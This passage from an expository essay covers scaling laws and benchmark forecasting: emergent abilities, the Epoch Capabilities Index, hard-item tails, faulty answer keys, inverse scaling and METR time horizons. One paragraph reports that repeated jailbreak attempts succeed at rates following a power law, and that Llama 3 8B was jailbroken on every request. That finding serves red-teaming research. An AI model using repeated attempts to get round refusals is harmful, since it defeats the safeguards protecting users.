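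In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found evidence against the metric explanation on multiple-choice benchmarks. They scored snapshots of models on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, using accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability given to the right option and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three measures began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold. This could happen if a model first learns what a plausible answer looks like. It would then give more probability to the right and wrong options together, and its score would improve only once it could tell them apart.

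*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained from different random starting points to add numbers. It scores each model on a continuous measure, its highest loss on any token of the answer. The scores still fall into two groups, runs that have learned the skill and runs that haven't. An average over many such runs could rise smoothly even if every individual run jumped. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as further cases where a jump remains.

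Other apparent jumps might come from having too few models to compare. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto combined results from many openly available model families, which gave them far more points along the curve than any one family could. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth sigmoid, and they could predict its steep part from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

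Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a strict metric can make steady progress look like a jump, but changing the metric doesn't get rid of every jump. The difference between a jump and steady progress may matter less for forecasting than it seems. Even if scores follow a smooth sigmoid, the data give very little indication of when they will start to climb if every model so far is on the lower tail.

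### Tasks that follow no simple curve

All these methods assume that scores rise with scale in some regular way. Lourie and colleagues checked this for 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were very noisy, or rose suddenly.

The 39% is probably too low. It includes only tasks whose scores follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task that follows a clean sigmoid is classed as a "breakthrough" and counted as irregular. Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up the test. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the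 models covered too narrow a range of loss.

The successful forecasts left out some tasks, though. Bhagia and colleagues excluded BoolQ and WinoGrande from their eight benchmarks because the results were noisy.

Lourie, Hu and Cho later worked with two other researchers to replace the formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). NeuNeu takes the scores from the first 20% of a language model's training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of held-out text, and is trained to predict how the scores will develop over the rest of the run. They trained it on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

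Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids fitted to each task. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two training runs would end up with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoids and 50% for guessing. On model families new to both methods, the sigmoids' error was about four times as large as on familiar ones.

The sigmoids had a big advantage because they used the true future loss rather than a predicted one. But they didn't use the early scores of the run being predicted, which turned out to matter most. A version of NeuNeu that used only those early scores, with no information about loss, achieved about 90% of the improvement.

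So a single sigmoid per task is a rough approximation, and a model's scores so far contain a lot of information that its average loss does not. The sigmoid is still useful, since an error of 3.56 points is small next to the rise of more than 80 points in the worked example. NeuNeu's task is also easier in one respect, because it continues a run that has already started. NeuNeu struggled on BoolQ, where its error of 5.3 points was not much better than the 7.0 points from always guessing the task's average score.

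### What models reach with a given amount of compute

Most people use models that were trained further after pretraining, and this later training varies widely between developers. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore asked how high models built with a given amount of pretraining compute can score. They collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of compute. They call this score the capability boundary.

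A sigmoid in the logarithm of compute fitted the boundary about as well as more flexible curves. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted boundary was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions; 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark; and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. Four of the six still fit well. On MATH, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary, so the same compute was producing better scores over time. This is fairly modest evidence of stability, because most of the periods were only three months long. Knowing the compute also helped less than one might expect. The share of later models under the boundary differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2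 percentage points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

An older estimate shows how quickly these relationships go out of date. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plotted the scores of models released up to early 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest level of MATH, the slope was about 17 points, with much more scatter.

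The GPQA figure is now dated, and even at the time it left out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because their compute was unknown. In the underlying data from Epoch AI, models with similar compute also differ widely in score. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, while DeepSeek-V2, released eleven months later, scored 42% with an estimated one-twentieth of the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase adds about 8 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58% just 16 months after that version of GPT-4, and compute growth at that rate would account for less than half of the 25-point gain.

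### How a capability index works

A single benchmark is informative only while models are on the steep part of its curve. A capability index combines many benchmarks to cover a wider range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The approach draws on item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

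The model gives each AI system a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The capabilities and difficulties aren't known beforehand, so the fitting program adjusts all of them together until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. This works because many systems have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, which links even systems that have none in common. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates.

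Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current version, which covers 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known faults in the tests, such as errors in 43% of the problems in the original version of FrontierMath's easier tiers. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, perhaps from different amounts of reasoning, only the highest counts.

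In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A system that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same improvement looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. So a system at 150 isn't twice as capable as one at 75, and the exponent of a power law fitted to the index would depend on where Epoch AI put the zero. It still makes sense to ask how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

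Reducing capability to one number loses information. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than the group's index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Still, a single factor explained nearly 80% of the variation between models in Ruan and colleagues' data on eight standard benchmarks.

The index is least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few systems do well on them, so nearly all the scores come from the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. In December 2025, the fit placed the hardest ones well beyond the best models of the time. It included FrontierMath Tier 4, which GPT-6 Astra nearly completed nine months later.

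## Why difficult benchmarks often improve slowly

Scores on a benchmark can improve slowly because the models tested are still on the flat lower end of an S-shaped link function. This is probably not the whole explanation, because benchmarks differ widely in how much scores improve with scale. *AI Cartography* (2026) estimated how steeply scores rise with scale across benchmarks, model architectures and other groupings. The standard deviation of the slope was 94.4% of its average. If the slopes followed a bell curve, about one in seven would be negative.

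Five other causes have some evidence behind them: a long tail of very hard items, errors that scale can't remove, skills that are rare in the training data, items on which larger models do worse, and tasks that are a poor match for the network learning them. (Long tasks have a further problem, because errors compound over many steps.)

### A long tail of very hard items

The clearest evidence on item difficulty comes from giving one model many attempts at the same problems. If a model solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. When p is 10%, that chance is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred.

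The average over a whole benchmark can behave very differently. If f(p) is the density of items with success probability p, the average failure rate after k attempts is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

When k is large, only items with a very small p still contribute, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Now suppose that near zero the density has the form f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1). If b is below 1, this rises towards zero, so there are a lot of extremely hard items. Substituting u = pk gives

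F(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp = C·k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which doesn't depend on k. The average failure rate therefore follows a power law with exponent b, even though the failure rate on each item falls exponentially.

For example, if b = 0.3 and f(p) = 0.3·p^(−0.7), the share of items with a success probability below x is x^0.3. The average score on one attempt is 23%, but 13% of the items have less than a one in a thousand chance of success, and 6% have less than one in ten thousand. The table compares this benchmark with one on which every item has a 23% chance of success.

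| Attempts | Failure rate, all items equal | Failure rate, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | about 4 in a trillion | 22% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 11% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 6% |

If the failure rate after k attempts is proportional to k^-b, with b = 0.3, halving it takes ten times as many attempts. The easier items are solved early, so after k attempts most of the unsolved ones have a per-attempt success probability below about 1/k.

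*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a sample of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs to fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with a single-attempt record of 43% at the time.

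On most tasks, the logarithm of the share solved roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts. The fit was poor for formal mathematical proofs, and the Pythia models solved no competitive programming problems from CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts.

MATH grades only the final answer, so some of Pythia-160M's successes were probably lucky guesses. Guessing matters less for stronger models. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to school maths problems, all with correct final answers, and found that over 90% used valid reasoning.

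These scores also assume that someone can pick out the correct attempt. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, the share of MATH problems it solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When majority voting or a scoring model chose the answer without an answer key, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the derivation above to explain the power law and tested this explanation on 128 MATH problems from the same data. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, and the distribution of success probabilities had the required tail near zero. They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law with exponent b only if the density behaves like p^(b−1) near zero.

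The fitted exponent rose steadily with model size, from 0.19 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.37 for one with 12 billion. The fits used the negative log of the success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once failures are rare. Halving this quantity takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model but only 6.5 times as many for the largest.

An exception supports the explanation. Other researchers had repeatedly tried to "jailbreak" models, meaning to get them to comply with harmful requests they should refuse. For most models the results followed a power law, but jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every request worked on it within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests.

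*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derives a similar curve from a statistical model of memorisation. A good fit to the average is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is convincing because of the results for individual problems.

This explanation concerns attempts by a fixed model. The same arithmetic would apply to training compute if models learned each item quickly but the compute needed varied enormously between items. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, but don't test, a similar explanation for pretraining loss, in which the loss is a sum of parts that shrink at different rates. The explanation also can't apply equally to every benchmark. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found a smooth gradient from easy to hard items in ARC-Challenge, but almost no spread in difficulty in some other material.

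Researchers can test for this cause by measuring performance on each benchmark item separately. If it is present, each item should improve quickly once it starts to improve, and removing the hardest items should make the average curve much steeper.

### Errors that scale does not remove

Some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys, which can cause correct answers to be marked wrong however good the model is. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the 128 school maths problems that Brown and colleagues gave it. The answer key was wrong for the remaining problem, which the model failed 10,000 times.

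If a share e of the items is faulty in this way, the measured failure rate is

measured failure = e + (1 − e) × true failure

For the easier tiers of the original FrontierMath, the error rate e was 0.43. At that rate, halving a model's true failure rate from 60% to 30% raises its measured score only from 23% to 40%. On a log-log plot of failure rate, the measured slope over that range is about a third of the true slope.

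Because of errors in FrontierMath, even a perfect solver would have scored only about 57%. The errors may explain much of the cap, just below 50%, that repeated attempts seemed to be approaching. Epoch AI's correction treats the highest possible score as 100%, which raises the best single run's score from 29% to about 51%. On Tier 4, where the error rate was 40%, the correction raises GPT-5 Pro's score from 13% to about 21%.

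Faulty grading programs have a subtler effect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results, sometimes rejecting the benchmark's own reference solution. Of 122 CodeContests problems that came with solutions in Python, 35 had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Some of those problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one. A model can still pass if it happens to produce the expected one, so the item looks very hard rather than impossible. Bad grading can thus lengthen the tail of hard items that produces the slow power law. (On SWE-bench Lite, at least, leaving out the unreliable problems made little difference to the results.)

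*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) describes an automatic way to find faulty items. If a benchmark measures one underlying ability, models that do well on one item should tend to do well on the others. For each pair of items, the method fits a curve that only rises or only falls, and measures how well it predicts results on one item from results on the other. If the curve falls for most pairs involving an item, that item's answer key may be wrong.

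Some error persists for reasons other than mistakes in the answer keys. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models that take both images and text, with language components of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of high-resolution images, and varied the image size. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to their results, replacing loss with the share of wrong answers and training data with the number of visual tokens (the pieces into which a model divides an image).

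The average error floor was 0.155 for reasoning questions and 0.073 for perception questions. Most floors were close to zero, but a minority of very high ones raised the averages. In a finer breakdown, the type of skill explained 37% of the variation in floors, and the type of image only 8%. Reading text and identifying objects mostly had floors near zero, while reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes had a floor of 0.78.

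Zhao and colleagues also followed each question through each of five model series. In 30.7% of these cases, average accuracy was below 20%, and they call these questions "ceiling bound". The probability that models gave to the right answer on such questions rose by only 0.014 from the quarter of configurations with the least compute to the quarter with the most, compared with 0.239 on questions of medium difficulty.

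Some of the 30% of questions classified as ceiling bound may still become answerable. The classification uses accuracy averaged over all model and image sizes, so it can include a question that only the largest model in a series can answer. The probability of the right answer rose by more than 0.05 in 32% of these cases and fell by more than 0.05 in 28%, so the average change is small partly because larger changes in opposite directions offset each other. An error of 0.78 is also about what a model would get by guessing among four or five options, so it may reflect a skill that models of up to 72 billion parameters haven't started to learn rather than a true floor.

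A larger model or more attempts can show whether an item is just very hard. But an item with a one in a million chance of success and an item with a wrong answer key both look impossible after 10,000 attempts, so someone still has to check the key.

### Skills that are rare in the training data

A model may also improve slowly on a benchmark because its training text contains few examples of the skills the benchmark tests. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples and the mix of text stays the same, a skill that appears a thousand times less often needs a thousand times as much text. Under compute-optimal training, where model size and data grow at the same rate, using that much text takes a million times the compute. Adding more text about the skill would take far less compute.

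Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured how evenly models improve across subjects and varieties of English. They trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, 85 on each of three datasets. If the error on each of two kinds of text follows a power law in compute, so does their ratio:

error on text of interest / error on baseline text = γ × compute^Δ

Here γ reflects the initial gap, and Δ is the baseline's exponent minus the other text's exponent. A positive Δ means the gap widens with scale.

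The gaps between academic subjects in MMLU mostly narrowed as compute increased. For models trained on one of the datasets, loss on science and maths questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the hundredfold range of compute, an exponent of about 0.10. Loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61, an exponent of about 0.15. The ratio of humanities loss to science and maths loss therefore fell from 1.29 to 1.03. Held and colleagues note that good legal and philosophical writing is scarce in web text, so scarcity here seems to have raised loss at low compute without slowing improvement as compute grew.

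Varieties of English showed the opposite pattern. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canadian English, but widened by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English and by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigerian English. On one dataset, Nigerian and Singaporean English began within a point of each other, but by 10^20 FLOP the gap with American English was about 5% for Nigerian English and 2% for Singaporean English.

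Across the ten varieties, the trend correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers online in each country, but showed no clear relation to the size of the initial gap. This fits the idea that rare material has a smaller exponent. However, the number of speakers is only a stand-in for the amount of training text, and ten varieties is a small sample. The effect is also small. A tenfold increase in compute changed these gaps by less than 1%, while it cut the loss on science and maths questions by about 20%.

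Rarity could therefore affect either the coefficient or the exponent, and these results include an example of each. A direct test would be to train two models with the same compute and include extra text about the skill in one model's training data. If rarity is the cause, that model should do much better on the benchmark, although the extra text would make no difference to items with wrong answer keys.

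### When larger models do worse

On some items, larger models score lower than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. These items hold back the average as models grow.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 items from five standard benchmarks. On 115 items (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28.4 percentage points. The share of such items was highest in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions (11.3%), and lowest in the science and maths part of MMLU (3.9%).

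Hakim's explanation is that larger models write longer answers, and the added length leads to mistakes. To test this, Hakim retested three small and four large models on the 115 items, with and without an instruction to answer briefly. The instruction limited answers to 50 words for maths and 10 for reading comprehension.

| Items | Small models' lead, normal prompt | Small models' lead, brief answers |
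|---|---|---|
| All inverse-scaling items | 44.2 points | 14.8 points |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU science and maths | 27.3 | −15.9 |

Brief answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. Asking for the answer alone, with no reasoning, cut the gap between the two groups further, to 7.8 points, but both became less accurate.

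Answer length probably matters, but the experiment may exaggerate its effect. Hakim chose items on which the large models had done badly and the small models had done well, so almost any change to the prompt would probably help the large models and hurt the small ones. Testing brief answers on ordinary items, or a different prompt change on the same items, would show how much of the gain is due to length. The two reversals also rest on only 13 items from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU. Brevity didn't help on BoolQ, and Hakim suggests this is because those questions require the model to combine several sentences, so the extra words are useful.

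Inverse scaling has too small an effect to explain much of the slow progress on benchmarks like these. A 28.4-point deficit on 7.7% of the items lowers the overall score by about two points. Inverse scaling can matter more on tests built around tricks or misleading patterns, where earlier researchers mostly found it. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that show the effect, identified 11.

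A wrong answer key can look like inverse scaling, because better models are more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong. The key is suspect if strong models all give the same short answer that is marked wrong, but overthinking is more likely if the answers marked wrong are long and differ from one another.

### Tasks that are hard for a particular network

A task can also be hard because it is poorly matched to the network learning it. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) studies this in a two-layer network simple enough to analyse mathematically. Before training, the network responds strongly to some patterns in its input and weakly to others, and it learns the strong ones first. If the jth strongest pattern has strength j^(−a), learning it takes a training time of about j^a, so by time t the network has learned about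 t^(1/a) patterns.

How fast the error falls depends on which patterns the task needs. Suppose that after the network has learned the first j patterns, the remaining error is proportional to j^(−as). Substituting j = t^(1/a) gives an error that falls as t^(−s). Bordelon and colleagues call a task hard if s is below 1, which means much of the task depends on patterns that the untrained network barely responds to. They think this is usual with real data.

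This calculation assumes that the strengths of the patterns never change. In practice, training also strengthens the patterns that the task needs, which researchers call feature learning. If the error falls as t^(−χ), the strengths in this model grow as t^(1−χ) on a hard task. Training for time t then achieves as much as training for t^(2−χ) would have done with fixed strengths, so the error falls as t^(−s(2−χ)). For this to be consistent, χ must equal s(2 − χ), which gives

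χ = 2s / (1 + s)

Feature learning raises an exponent of 0.5 to 0.67 and an exponent of 0.1 to 0.18, so the exponent nearly doubles on the hardest tasks. When s is 1 or more, feature learning can lower the error but doesn't change the exponent.

The gain in compute is smaller, because feature learning doesn't change the exponent for model size, which is a × s on hard tasks. With a = 2 and s = 0.5, the size exponent stays at 1, while the training-time exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Combining the two as in the Chinchilla formula raises the compute exponent from 0.33 to 0.40, so halving the error takes 5.7 times the compute instead of 8 times.

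An earlier paper on networks with fixed features, *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), had found that networks free to learn features had substantially different compute exponents from its predictions. To test the new theory, Bordelon and colleagues trained deeper networks to reproduce curves of varying difficulty. The predicted exponents were accurate across different curves and different activation functions, which determine how each unit in the network responds to its input. The prediction also held for images of handwritten digits, but for small colour photographs the error eventually fell faster than predicted.

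The theory shows that the same task can have different exponents for different learners, and that a small exponent need not be permanent. We can infer much less from it about the exponents of language models, because their error is measured differently and they are trained with a different algorithm. A good test of this cause is to train one network normally and another with its features frozen. On a hard task, the frozen network's error should fall with a smaller exponent.

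### Is the test slow, or the model?

Wrong answer keys are a flaw only in the test, so correcting them raises scores immediately without any change to the models. The mismatch that Bordelon and colleagues describe depends mostly on the model, because the same task can be hard for one network and easy for another.

The other causes depend on both the problems and the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers create the long tail of hard problems by deliberately including a wide range of difficulty. The tail also depends on the model, since the exponents for the Pythia models ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 on the same 128 problems. Rarity depends on which skills the designers test and which texts the developers collect for training. Inverse scaling depends partly on the prompt, which is separate from both the problem and the trained model.

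An average score doesn't show which of these causes is responsible. If a model gains five points on a benchmark, it may have become slightly more likely to solve every item, or it may now always solve one item in twenty that it never solved before. In the second case, progress could be about to speed up if the remaining items are hard, or could already be over if they are broken.

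## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

The length of the tasks a model can complete has no upper limit, so it can still show progress when a percentage score is close to 100% and has little room to rise. An improvement that barely changes a benchmark score can double that length.

### How errors compound

Suppose that a task has n steps, that the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. The probability of success is then

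q = (1 − ε)^n

Taking logarithms gives n = ln q / ln(1 − ε). When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the number of steps the model completes with probability q is

n ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

For a 50% chance of success, ln(1/q) is about 0.69. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong therefore completes 69-step tasks half the time, and halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles the length to 138 steps. The table shows the effect of repeated halvings.

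| Error per step | Step accuracy | Success rate on 100-step tasks | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 2% | 17 |
| 2% | 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 1% | 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 78% | 277 |
| 0.125% | 99.875% | 88% | 554 |

Step accuracy improves by less and less, and the success rate on 100-step tasks follows an S-shaped curve, but the task length doubles in every row. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks, but their length still doubles in every row. Compared with the tasks the model completes at 50% success, those it completes at 80% are about a third as long, and those it completes at 99% are about 1/69 as long.

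*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this model to argue that benchmarks of short tasks give a false impression of slowing progress. It suggests that if the economic value of AI depends on the length of the tasks it can do, spending more on compute might be worthwhile even when accuracy on short tasks hardly changes.

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it is given a word from the list and has to look up the number and add it to a running total. In the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. The gains from size showed no sign of diminishing, though they didn't try to fit a scaling law because they had at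 most four sizes per family.

In another version, the model had to add up many words in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. By the formula above, those lengths correspond to errors on about 0.010% and 0.052% of steps. Distinguishing the two models with single-step questions would take more than ten thousand of them.

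Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider what happens when two developers' compute grows exponentially but one's grows faster. On any measure with an upper limit, such as accuracy, the gap between their models eventually shrinks to nothing, because both approach the same limit. On a measure that grows as a power of compute, such as task length, the gap keeps widening. (The dividing line is very low: roughly speaking, the gap lasts if the measure grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.)

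Both kinds of measure can describe the same models, so the choice depends on what the user wants. In Fogelson and colleagues' example, a software engineer who checks an AI's work every few hours cares about accuracy over that interval, which can't exceed 100%. But an engineer who wants to hand over longer and longer jobs will keep benefiting from better models.

### What this implies for compute

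The compounding argument removes the ceiling, but it doesn't make compute more productive. If mistakes are rare and independent, the error per step is roughly proportional to the reducible loss, as on tests that require an exact answer, so it falls with the same exponent as compute grows. The length of task a model can complete rises with that exponent.

With an exponent of 1/6, doubling the task length takes 64 times the compute, or three years if compute increases fourfold a year. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times the compute, using the original Chinchilla values. With the lower exponent of 0.10 that Videau and colleagues found, halving the error would take about a thousand times the compute, or five years at fourfold growth.

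If task length scaled as compute to the power of 1/6, and compute grew fourfold each year, task length would grow by only 26% a year. Measured task lengths have grown far faster.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's 2025 blog post of the same title explains that it measures length because AI agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

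Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how the method works and reanalyse the data. The collection they used has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Several engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as its length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve of the form

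ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t. A larger α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. The probability is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). How long the model itself takes doesn't enter into it. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes.

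In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, and every 130.8 days among models released since 2023. It updated the measure in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results for the latest public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, three years would bring ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, while the calculation from loss predicts only one doubling.

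The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Estimates for the best models are especially uncertain because the January test suite had few tasks that they couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

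When Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary freely with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale, they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. It also means that human time isn't the simple count of steps that the compounding model would require. But the similar difficulty of short tasks can't explain the recent doublings of the horizon, which happened well above 30 minutes, where the relationship is close to a straight line.

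A more serious limitation is that METR mostly uses tasks that a program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would affect only the coefficient, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the METR trend. So the 3.6-month doubling time probably applies to well-defined software tasks and may be too short for messier work.

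### How the time horizon grows with training compute

METR's trend covers models that differ in compute, data, training methods and other ways. To isolate the effect of compute, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developer used nearly the same methods for every size of model. If the time horizon is a power law in compute, each family should form a straight line on a log-log plot, and the two lines should have the same slope.

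Their dataset has only 30 points, and most of the horizons are estimates. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They fitted one slope to all the points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark.

The line fitted well but flattened at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suspected this was because Meta had trained all the Llama models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text instead of using more data for larger models. To correct for this, they used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss from its size and training data, then found the least compute that could have reached the same loss. Replacing actual compute with this figure raised the share of variation explained by the common slope from 90.6% to 94.9%.

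The corrected slope was about 0.454. At that slope, ten times the compute would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon would take 4.6 times the compute, compared with 64 times for an exponent of 1/6. The table compares the trends in METR's data with what these exponents imply if compute grows fourfold a year.

| Estimate | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| Compute alone, exponent of 1/6 | 36 months |
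| Compute alone, exponent of 0.454 | 13 months |
| METR, whole record | 6.5 months |
| METR, models since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| November 2026 update, according to Faisal | 3.6 months |

At the slope Whitfill and colleagues measured, growth in training compute would account for about half of the growth rate in task length over METR's whole record, and a little over a quarter of the latest rate. The rest would have to come from something else, such as better training methods.

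The slope of 0.454 is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their evidence decisive, partly because it comes from only two model families. Even after the correction, a curve that flattens with compute fitted somewhat better than a straight line, so the slope could be lower for today's much larger models. If GPT-4's horizon was four minutes, some of these models probably fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon, which could also make the slope too high.

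Still, a slope nearly three times the exponent for loss suggests that the simple model of compounding errors leaves something out.

### Where the simple model fails

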